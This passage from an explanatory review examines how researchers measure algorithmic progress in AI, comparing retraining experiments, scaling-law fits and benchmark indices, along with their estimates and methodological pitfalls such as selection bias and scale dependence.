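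Grace also expected easily measured qualities to improve faster than vague ones, particularly when developers use the measurements as targets. For example, how well speech recognition works in one setting is easier to measure than the range of settings in which it works. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that developers had tuned the newer solvers to the libraries of problems in their comparison, which may exaggerate progress. Grace saw little sign of such tuning in the SAT contests, because solvers improved more on random problems, which the organisers replaced every time, than on problems that stayed the same. But nobody has the long record of vague qualities needed to check whether they improve more slowly than easily measured ones.

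### How the scale changes the trend

Whether progress is speeding up or slowing down can depend on the unit of measurement. In Grace's example, when a chess program becomes faster, the number of positions it examines rises in proportion to its speed. But the number of moves it looks ahead rises only with the logarithm of its speed, and its Elo rating rises in roughly the same way.

If a chess program's speed doubles every year for ten years, it can examine about 1,000 times as many positions in the same time. If each further level takes six times the speed, an estimate that Grace cites, the program searches fewer than four levels deeper. At 60 Elo per doubling, its rating rises by 600 points. Progress therefore accelerates when measured in positions but is steady when measured in levels or Elo. It slows almost to nothing when measured by the percentage of games won against one fixed opponent,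 as that percentage approaches 100. The Elo gain per doubling also shrinks eventually. In Hippke's tests, it fell from about 300 points at very low compute to about 30 after ten doublings.

Current chess software shows the same contrast. Stockfish's developers say that users who moved from version 14 to version 17 could analyse games at least six times faster at about the same quality. The Elo gains are less striking. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo on version 17, and in 2026 Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more, which sounds modest for a year's work. Elo gains from matches between versions of one program also tend to be too high. Such matches gave a gap of 631 points between Stockfish 3 and 13, while a list covering many programs gave 379.

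The slowdown that Grace reported in machine learning depends partly on measuring progress in percentage points of accuracy, because a one-point gain removes a larger share of the errors when few are left. Her report also came out a year after AlexNet cut the error rate in an image-recognition contest to about 15%, compared with about 25% for its rivals.

### From fixed tasks to general ability

General ability has no fixed task or agreed score, so someone must first choose the tasks and decide how much each counts. Sherry and Thompson left even chess out of their survey because it has no provably best answer to compare programs against. In integer programming, the measured speed-up on a single library of problems with clear answers ranged from 37-fold to 8,125-fold, depending on how the researchers scored failures. Scoring general ability requires far more such choices, and some forecasters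 have instead asked researchers to guess how far the field has come.

Learning also makes software progress harder to separate from hardware progress. Stockfish has used a small neural network to judge positions since version 12, and running the finished program on an old PC doesn't measure the computation used to train that network. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that had required more compute than developers once had, because counting it would make human research look more productive than it was. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that researchers may have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but need faster computers to find out which ones work. If so, a slowdown in chip progress would eventually slow software progress too, and forecasters could not treat the two rates as independent.

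Comparing software on old and new machines is also harder with trained models. An old chess program on a faster computer searches further and plays better, but an old image classifier on a faster chip gives the same answers sooner. To find out what the methods of 2012 could achieve on today's hardware, researchers have to use those methods to train a new model.

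## Experiments that retrain old and new models

In a retraining experiment, researchers choose a level of performance, train one model with an old method and another with a new method until each reaches it, and compare the FLOP each needed to calculate the efficiency gain. Because the researchers train the models themselves, they know how much compute each one used and can give both the same data. But they can rarely afford to train large models, so most of these experiments use a tiny fraction of the compute that commercial developers use.

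### Image classifiers from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown set AlexNet's accuracy as the target. A model reached it when its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test photographs. They calculated each newer design's training compute by multiplying the FLOP needed for one training image by the number of images in an epoch (one pass through the training set) and the number of epochs the model took to match AlexNet. They mostly used public code with its recommended settings. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, gives an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. Researchers have found that the price-performance of GPUs and AI chips grows by 21% to 49% a year, which would give a 4-fold to 16-fold gain over that period.

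Most of the gain came from learning more from each image. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer epochs than AlexNet and half as many FLOP per epoch. GoogLeNet, from 2014, used 2.6 times as many FLOP per epoch as AlexNet but needed 11 times fewer epochs.

The estimated 44-fold gain is sensitive to training details. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters, mattered more. Many of the newer models first matched AlexNet at exactly epoch 31, when the standard schedule cut the learning rate tenfold. A smoother schedule often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four, although the models ended up no more accurate. If the compute needed halves every 16 months, a factor of four equals 32 months of progress.

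The comparison also starts after AlexNet had succeeded. OpenAI notes that the first system with a new ability may reduce the compute required from an impossible amount to a merely large one, and suspects that these first reductions contribute more to progress than later ones. A retraining experiment can't measure them, because nobody can train the older method to the target performance. The comparison also leaves out the compute used in development, including the automated searches that produced some of the newer designs.

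Efficiency improved faster on some other tasks, at least over short periods. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched a 2014 system at translating English into French while using 61 times less compute. A larger Transformer matched a stronger 2016 system with 9 times less compute.

### LSTMs and Transformers

Until about 2017, the strongest language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and updates a running summary of fixed size. To use a word from 200 tokens earlier, it has to carry the relevant information through 200 updates. In the Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones, with more weight on those that matter, instead of relying on a running summary. A Transformer can also process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits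 GPUs. Nearly all the leading language models since then have been Transformers.

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions had made language models more efficient. Ho and colleagues had estimated from published models that the compute requirement halved about every eight months, which Gundlach and colleagues take as a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. To find where that gain came from, they began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component to see how much it contributes. They took a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped in the older version of each component, and measured the compute needed to reach a prediction error of 5.3. (This is the L of the scaling law, so lower is better, and 5.3 was the lowest level that every version could reach.)

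| Component | What it does | Efficiency gain of the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Transforms the output of each artificial neuron | 1.17 |
| Position encoding | Marks where each token stands in the text | 1.44 |
| Placement of normalisation | Rescales numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Type of normalisation | Rescales with a simpler formula | 1.09 |
| Optimiser | Turns errors into changes to the parameters | 1.87 |
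| Learning-rate schedule | Varies the size of the training steps | Under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubled efficiency. Papers that propose an improvement tend to report larger gains than later papers that test it, and larger gains than Gundlach and colleagues found.

The combined gain is also smaller than the separate gains imply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer that kept the modern optimiser's basic method but had the older version of everything else in the table. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer would be 3.4 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.3 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Replacing one component at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributes. The 1.3 figure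 is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7.

The whole change from an LSTM to the modern Transformer gave a 6.3-fold gain at this scale. Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other papers: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these factors give a total gain of 60, and 22,000 is more than 350 times larger.

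### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues found the missing factor when they varied the size of the models. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 11 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, choosing learning rates to suit each size. As compute increased, the Transformer's error fell faster than the LSTM's. According to Epoch AI's summary of the results, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which makes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers a scale-dependent innovation. The modern and retro Transformers improved at almost the same rate, so the refinements in the table seem to give a small, constant gain.

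Gundlach and colleagues found one other large scale-dependent gain, which came from correcting a mistake. A developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more training tokens. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the model and its data should grow at the same rate, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. The two recommendations nearly agree at the small scales Kaplan and colleagues tested but diverge as compute budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without new training runs.

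They then extrapolated all the curves to the amounts of compute used to train real models. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level they use for 2023, the switch to Transformers gives a gain of 725 times, the corrected balance 3.7 times, and everything else 2.6 times. Multiplied together, these give about 6,930, roughly a third of the 22,000. At 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the level they use for 2025, the total is 21,400. The switch to Transformers accounts for 68% of this gain, or 91% when combined with the corrected balance. These percentages are shares of the gain's logarithm, the usual way to divide a gain whose parts multiply.

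A revised version of the paper lowers the 2023 total from 6,930 to 3,360, with a range of 485 to 35,860 depending on the assumptions. It attributes 72% of the gain to the Transformer and 88% to the two scale-dependent changes together. The revision changed the estimated size of the gain much more than it changed the finding that these two changes account for most of it.

That range is unsurprisingly wide, given how far the curves are extended. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimates at 10²³ depend on the trend continuing over a millionfold increase in compute. The gain might also grow at a different rate at larger scales. The figure of 2 × 10²³ FLOP comes from a trend line through notable models, and the largest runs of 2025 used more than 500 times as much.

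The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and little time on scaling LSTMs. A single setting can matter a great deal. When Gundlach and colleagues turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, the error of one LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. Better settings at larger sizes might narrow the gap or even change its slope. Other evidence on the slope is mixed. An earlier study of speech models found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, while a study of translation found little difference between Transformers and Transformer-LSTM hybrids.

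The choice of innovations also matters. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, tokenisation or mixture-of-experts models. They count mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Both studies found that the gain grows with compute, but at different rates. Gundlach and colleagues also leave out post-training. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems also works better at larger scales, because a model has to solve some problems before a developer can reward it for success, but nobody has measured the gain as a function of compute.

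### Why no single yearly rate fits

If the efficiency gain depends on scale, larger training runs alone can look like better software. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by the AI safety researcher Byrnes (2026), gives an example. Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, then spend seven years training larger Transformers without changing anything else about the method. If the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 scale and 10N times at 2025 scale, the efficiency gain over the LSTM grows tenfold during those seven years.

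Measured against the LSTM, the efficiency gain rose from N in 2018 to 10N in 2025. This looks like a tenfold improvement in software over seven years, or 39% a year (Byrnes says 50%). But a developer with a 2018 budget in 2025 would get exactly the same model as in 2018, so the apparent improvement comes from larger budgets. Byrnes argues that this effect explains most of the eight-month halving time.

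The same reasoning works for any two methods. Leave aside the part of the error that no model can remove, and suppose that the rest falls in proportion to C^(−a) with the old method and C^(−b) with the new one, where C is training compute. To match a new model trained with C FLOP, the old method needs G times as much, and

G = k × C^(b/a − 1)

where k is a constant. If the new curve is a third steeper, b/a is 4/3 and G grows with the cube root of compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.2-fold a year in the compute of leading models. The cube root of 4.2 is 1.61, so measured efficiency would rise by 61% a year with no change in method.

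Their curves show growth of 63% a year for a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers when the baseline is the LSTM. The same models show a constant twofold gain over an ordinary Transformer, and therefore no growth. Both figures are correct answers to different questions.

A forecaster usually needs the rate of software progress measured against current software. Suppose that, with today's software, human-level AI would need a million times the compute of today's largest run, and that training compute grows fourfold a year. If software progress is 63% a year, the earlier formula gives a wait of 7.4 years. But if that 63% comes only from comparing larger Transformers with LSTMs, the right figure for software progress is zero and the wait is 10 years, because today's run already uses a Transformer.

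The measured rate of progress also depends on the scale of compute. Forethought puts the gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400-fold, a doubling every seven months, if compute grows as it actually did. If compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is 155-fold, a doubling every 13 months, and nearly all of it comes from the switch to Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues give a gain of only 20-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is hard to reconcile with the 26-fold gain they measured at a smaller scale.

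Scale-dependence probably can't explain all of the progress. Epoch AI notes that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than an old method applied at larger scales. The two explanations can overlap, however, because better data may itself change the slope of the scaling curve.

Gundlach and colleagues describe long stretches of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. Growing budgets can turn this uneven progress into a steady trend, which would slow if budgets stopped growing, even if researchers had as many ideas as before. The Transformer's advantage was about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but another method could conceivably look worse than its rivals in small tests and still win at large scales, so a good idea might go unnoticed.

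### GPT-2 for 73 dollars

Reproducing an old model's performance with today's methods is another way to avoid extrapolation. OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019. Karpathy estimates in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* that training it cost about $43,000, based on 32 Google TPU v3 chips running for a week at $8 an hour each. In January 2026, Karpathy's program nanochat trained a model that scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on CORE, a combination of 22 benchmarks. The run took three hours on eight H100s and cost $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

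Part of that fall comes from better chips. Byrnes suggests a rough division:

600 = 6 (hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (optimisations) × 8 (data)

The hardware figure is based on the assumption that price-performance grew by 30% a year. Optimisations make a program use its chips more efficiently, which saves time and money without reducing the FLOP count. Byrnes offers the other three factors as plausible guesses and did not test them. By this breakdown, algorithms and data together made training 40 times more efficient, or 1.7 times a year. Algorithms alone account for only 26% a year.

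The total also changes quickly. On nanochat's public leaderboard, training time fell from 3.04 hours in late January to 2.02 hours in early March, mostly because contributors switched to a different dataset. At the same hourly price, the 2.02-hour run would cost about $48, or about 1/900 of what GPT-2 cost to train.

Many of nanochat's improvements came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error on eight H100s. The hardware stays the same, so the gains come from software. METR (2026) analyzed the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026, as training time fell 31-fold, from 45 to 1.43 minutes. Techniques taken from existing papers and software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest a factor of 1.6. Much of the early progress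 was catching up with methods that researchers already knew, so the 31-fold gain overstates how fast the field was improving.

METR cites two analyses that found FLOP efficiency has grown by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year since GPT-2. Their total gains differ because one measures a 707-fold speed-up on fixed hardware, which includes faster arithmetic and better use of memory, while the other measures a roughly 75-fold fall in cost. The yearly rate is close to the 1.7 implied by Hernandez and Brown's image classifiers and by Byrnes's division of the nanochat figure.

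A newer retraining experiment can be used to check Byrnes's guesses. In *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, chose one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of these with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a quarter of what nanochat's three-hour run used. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because prediction error is not a fair measure for models trained on different texts. The 2025 recipe was 3.7 times as efficient as GPT-2's, a gain of 24% a year, which is very close to Byrnes's 26%. The newer data gave a larger, 12-fold gain.

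Patel and Han describe the gains from newer recipes and newer data as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Multiplying the separate gains would give a 44-fold improvement in compute efficiency, but the newest recipe and newest data together improved it by 57% a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Part of the shortfall may be noise, since the benchmarks give uneven results at this scale and some comparisons required extrapolation. But Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined components of the Transformer.

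Experiments at 10¹⁹ FLOP also don't measure progress that matters mainly in large runs. Karpathy found that some settings tuned on small models failed on larger ones, and Patel and Han argue that much research on model design has gone into making large runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or slow down sharply. A change that keeps a run of 10²⁵ FLOP from failing may save no compute in a small model that would have trained well without it.

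## Statistical estimates from published models

Researchers can't afford to repeat the largest training runs, but developers have published some of the results. For many models, outsiders know or can estimate the training compute, the release date and the scores on common benchmarks. Researchers can use these records to estimate software progress, either by tracking the least compute any model has used to reach a given score or by fitting a scaling law to all the models at once, with an extra term for the passage of time. Neither method isolates the effect of software as well as an experiment would, because newer models usually have better software, more compute and more data all at once.

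### Tracking the least compute

The simpler method starts from the first model to reach some level of performance. The researcher lists each later model that reached the same level with less training compute than any before it, plots compute on a logarithmic scale against release date, and fits a straight line to the points. The slope gives the rate of software progress. Ho and colleagues did this for two levels of prediction error. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a language model from 2019, halved every 11.7 months, and the compute needed to match ALiBi, a later model, halved every 16.6 months. Efficiency therefore grew by factors of about 2.0 and 1.7 a year.

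Each line is fitted to only a handful of models, so one unusual pair can ruin it. In an extreme example from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year.

The choice of performance level can also change the answer tenfold in image recognition, and Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why. Early models could have reached an easy level with a little more compute, so software seems to have contributed little. They might never have reached a hard level with any realistic amount of compute, in which case software seems to have contributed almost everything.

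### Adding time to a scaling law

In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one formula to about a hundred image classifiers, which avoided having to choose a performance level. They estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. That interval includes the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found by retraining models. Erdil and Besiroglu attributed about 45% of the improvement in image classification to algorithms, 45% to compute and 10% to larger datasets.

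Ho and colleagues then adapted the method to language models. They took the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β and replaced the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D with effective quantities that grow as software improves:

L = E + A/N′^α + B/D′^β

N′ = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀))

D′ = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year a model came out and Y₀ is a reference year. Better software raises the value of each parameter at rate n and the value of each token at rate d. The exponents α and β describe how quickly the error falls as the model and its dataset grow. Ho and colleagues mostly left out E, the part of the error that no model can remove, because their data weren't enough to estimate it reliably. They found that leaving it out hardly changed the results.

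The halving time follows from the two rates. Effective parameters double every (ln 2)/n years and effective data every (ln 2)/d years. Since training compute is about 6ND, the compute needed for a fixed error falls at the rate n + d, and it halves every

T = (ln 2)/(n + d)

years. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, for example, the compute requirement would halve every 8 months.

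Both n and d are calculated from fitted parameters. For data, these are β and b, where b is how fast the error term shrinks each year when the dataset stays the same size. The rate d is b/β, which expresses a year of progress as the amount of extra data that would have had the same effect.

Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and 25 tests of their own. Each result measured how well a model predicted text from Wikipedia or from Penn Treebank, an older collection. About 230 of the models, dating from 2012 to 2023, had enough information to use. They compared around 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its error from the rest. Their preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in the errors of the models left out.

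In the first version of their paper, from March 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3). The summary of the later conference version still gives about eight months, but they now put the 90% interval at 2 to 22 months, or 1.5 to 64 times a year. The later interval is wider, although a 90% interval would normally be narrower than a 95% one.

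The interval widened partly because the first one described only the preferred formula, while the second pools most of the formulas that the paper compares in detail. In the first version, pooling the best ten had already given 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review Ho wrote in February 2026, adds that the wider interval reflects updated data, and that Whitfill had found a bug in the code that made little difference to the numbers.

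The narrow interval still appears in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), and the *International AI Safety Report* gives a nearly identical range of 2 to 6 times a year.

Small changes in the halving time make a large difference over a decade. The preferred formula in the conference version gives 6.1 months instead of 8.4. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, a halving time of 8.4 months implies a gain of about 7,400-fold, and 6.1 months implies more than 200,000-fold. The 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain lies between these. No pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, so the total gain is an extrapolation, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge.

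The data are also too thin to show much about shorter periods. Ho and colleagues tested whether the pace had changed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. It seemed faster after each date, but the difference was large only for 2017, and they warn that the test could miss smaller changes. When they left out the Transformers, the 95% interval for the halving time ran from −31 to 35 months, which includes the possibility that software was getting worse. Data like these could easily fail to show a quiet period of two or three years.

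The method also reveals little about individual inventions. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer made training about 7 times more efficient, while Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolated curves give 725 times. Ho and colleagues' formula allowed the Transformer to lower the error by a fixed percentage, but not to change how quickly error falls with scale. Formulas in which the exponents changed over time fitted the data nearly as well, so the published models could not show whether progress depended on scale.

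### Software progress as a residual

Researchers in these studies measure software progress as the improvement that remains after they subtract the effect of compute. Economists measure productivity growth similarly, as the part of a country's growth that remains after they subtract the estimated contribution of extra workers and machines. That remainder includes better technology, but also anything the economists forgot to count or counted wrongly.

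Some of that remainder isn't software progress in any useful sense. If developers train on questions that resemble a benchmark, scores rise while compute stays the same. Scores also rise without an increase in measured compute when a reasoning model does more computation to answer, because researchers usually count only training compute. Ho and colleagues also suspect that some researchers switched to more favourable scoring methods over time, though they doubt this could explain such large gains. Their method can't separate better data from better use of the same data, so their estimate covers all of software progress despite the paper's title.

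An error in the assumed effect of compute distorts the estimate of software progress twice, because that effect is first subtracted from the total gain and then used to convert the remainder into an equivalent increase in compute. Suppose that each year scores rise by 6 points and compute grows tenfold. If tenfold compute is worth 4 points, software added the other 2, the same gain as from 10^(2/4), or about 3.2, times as much compute. If tenfold compute is worth only 2 points, software added 4, the same gain as from 10^(4/2), or 100, times as much compute. Halving the assumed effect of compute therefore raises the estimate of software progress from about 3.2 to 100 times a year.

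### When better developers choose different amounts of compute

The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good software. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption biases the result, because developers' methods differ in quality, and developers choose how much compute and data to use after small experiments have shown them how good their methods are.

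To keep the algebra simple, Whitfill considers only data and drops the irreducible error. The error of a model is then

ln L = ln B − β ln D − b(Y − Y₀) − βε

where ε is the developer's advantage over the average software of that year. Nobody observes ε, so a researcher who fits the formula has to leave it out. That does no harm if ε is unrelated to the size of the dataset. If the two are related, the estimate of β is wrong, and so is b/β, the rate of software progress.

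The direction of the error depends on which developers use the most data. Firms with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, since both take good engineers. The fit then attributes the benefit of their better algorithms to data and underestimates software progress. But a firm with much better algorithms might already have the best model and see no need for a huge dataset, while its weaker rivals compensate with more data. In that case, large datasets look less useful than they are, and the fit overestimates software progress.

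Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. When the correlation between a developer's advantage and the logarithm of its dataset size was 0.5, the method's estimate averaged 16.5% a year. When the correlation was −0.5, it averaged 93%. These are continuous rates, equivalent to yearly growth factors of 1.57, 1.18 and 2.5. The exact numbers depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

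Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed give some evidence on which case is closer to the truth. They put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. If that gap is entirely bias, the estimated growth rate of software progress is about nine times too high, and a threefold gain per year would shrink to 13%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their dataset.

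A ninefold correction is probably too large. Selection can't affect a retraining experiment, because the researchers decide which software gets how much compute. In one such experiment, Patel and Han varied both the training recipe and the data and found a gain of 57% a year. Their models were small, so the figure might not hold for large ones, but it is well above 13% and well below a threefold gain.

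### A capability index built from many benchmarks

One remedy for selection bias is to estimate the effect of compute only from models that share the same software. Developers often release a family of models in several sizes, trained in the same way on the same data, so differences in performance within the family come mainly from compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes this approach. It also deals with the short useful life of benchmarks by combining 38 of them into a single measure of capability.

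The measure works much like the scoring of school examinations that contain different questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assume that

score = σ(a(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100% and a describes how sharply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A 2020 model and a 2025 model may have no benchmark in common, but other models that took both sets of tests connect them. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

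To estimate software progress, they assume that

C = k ln F + q

where F is training compute and q is the quality of the software. They estimate k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and get an average of 0.168. They then calculate q for the most capable models of each period, leaving out distilled ones, and find that it rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a year's improvement in q would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times more compute.

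That figure depends heavily on which Llama generation k comes from. Llama 2 alone gives a gain of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho, Denain and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different. They trust it less but had no strong reason to drop it. They put the full range at 1 to 50 times a year, though Ho's later review lists it as 2 to 50. They also tried several other methods on Epoch AI's data.

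| Method | Efficiency gain a year |
|---|---|
| Effect of compute from Llama families, most capable models | 6 (1 to 50) |
| Effect of compute from Llama families, models with the best software | 9 (3 to 40) |
| Effect of compute from all models, ignoring dates | 2.7 (1.1 to 6.5) |
| Regression on compute and release date together | 20 (7 to 40) |
| Least compute at ten levels of capability | 10 (2 to 400) |

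The third and fourth rows show how much the treatment of time matters. When the researchers ignore release dates, the fit attributes some software progress to compute, which grew over the same period, so the estimate of software progress is too low. When they include release dates, the fit has to separate the effects of compute and release date, which increased together, so small quirks in the data can change the result. Estimating k within families avoids both problems but leaves only twelve models to work with. All but the last of the five methods also assume that the gain is the same at every scale, because there were too few models to test this.

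Training on benchmark-like questions seems to explain little of the result. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers report scores on with ones they don't. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. That difference is small next to the roughly 0.55 units that frontier capability gains each year, and it could easily be due to chance.

The index shows changes in pace better than the older data does. The capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, a near doubling that the researchers link to reasoning models. In simulations, their method for spotting such changes detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the cases where none had occurred. The index alone can't show whether compute or software caused a change.

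### Catching up with the best models

The highest prominent estimate comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025). For each of twelve performance levels, Scher tracked the least training compute used to reach that level among models released between March 2023 and September 2025. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and measured performance with an average of ten benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The efficiency gain ranged from 2× to 30,000× per year, with a median of 16×. An average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most was 57×.

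The 30,000 figure comes from a level that Grok 3 reached first, with a very large training run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Scher agrees that nobody improved software tenfold in that week. A commenter argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result, since both may have used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient training. When Scher removed the two models, the weighted average was 44 and the median was still 16, and the commenter withdrew that objection.

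Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B. It performed better and took about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it produces so many more tokens that it costs more to run than the older, larger model. Part of the apparent gain in training efficiency is therefore computation that moved from training to use, where the method doesn't count it.

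Scher calls all this catch-up progress, meaning the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's performance. Developers catching up can train on the outputs of the leading models, and they know in advance that the goal is achievable. Scher expects catch-up progress of 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The commenter, who thought the method exaggerated progress, still forecast that the compute needed to reach one level of performance would fall 13-fold over the following year.

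### Why small models seem to improve faster

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses one dataset to study both ends of the range. The dataset covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A regression splits each model's score into the effects of compute, release period and developer, plus a remainder specific to that model. This avoids the assumption that all developers have equally good software, but it only partly solves the selection problem, because a developer's methods can also change from one model to the next.

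Progress shared by all developers made training 7.5 times more efficient between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so this corresponds to a gain of roughly 3.5 times per year.

Training compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 7.5 is only about a fifth of the combined growth, so Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. When they repeated the analysis on mathematics problems, compute explained somewhat less, about 73% to 75%.

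The 5,000-fold figure relies on an outside guess that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. One commenter on Scher's post estimated about 2 × 10²⁶, which would make the growth 250-fold. With the same fitted effect of compute, scaling would then explain about three-quarters of the improvement between the two models, rather than more than 100%. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models whose compute figures came from the source of the higher guess, and compute was still the main driver.

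The results for small models are very different. Google's Flan-UL2 reached a modest score on MMLU-Pro with about 10²³ FLOP, and NVIDIA's Minitron 4B later did slightly better with 50 times less compute. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold. At a fixed score, the whole reduction in compute counts as software progress. Some of it comes from distillation, since NVIDIA made Minitron by shrinking a larger model and training the smaller version on the larger model's outputs.

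Estimates also depend on how researchers choose the models. Even after allowing for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient with compute as one at the 10th. Tracking the least compute needed to reach a given performance level therefore selects the luckiest or most specialised models, and the best model will be more extreme when there are more models to choose from. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, going from 5 models to 50 at a given level would lower the record by a factor of almost five, even if typical software did not improve. Errors in the compute estimates have the same effect, because a model whose compute is underestimated is likely to set a record.

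Catch-up rates of 20 or 60 times a year are therefore a poor guide to how much further a frontier developer can get with a given training run.

### A plateau that may not be real

Mertens and colleagues' coefficients imply that shared software progress had produced an efficiency gain of 7.8 times by the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, and 7.5 times by the last one. Taken literally, this means shared progress stopped for most of a year. But the margins of error allow for moderate growth, and the dataset excludes reasoning models because nobody knew how much compute they used when answering. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes reasoning models, shows progress speeding up over roughly the same months.

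Another large dataset shows little change on some tasks. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, the limit fitted to earlier generations still described later ones, with an error below 2%. In mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising. If software progress were equally fast on all tasks, later models should have exceeded the old limits on all six benchmarks.

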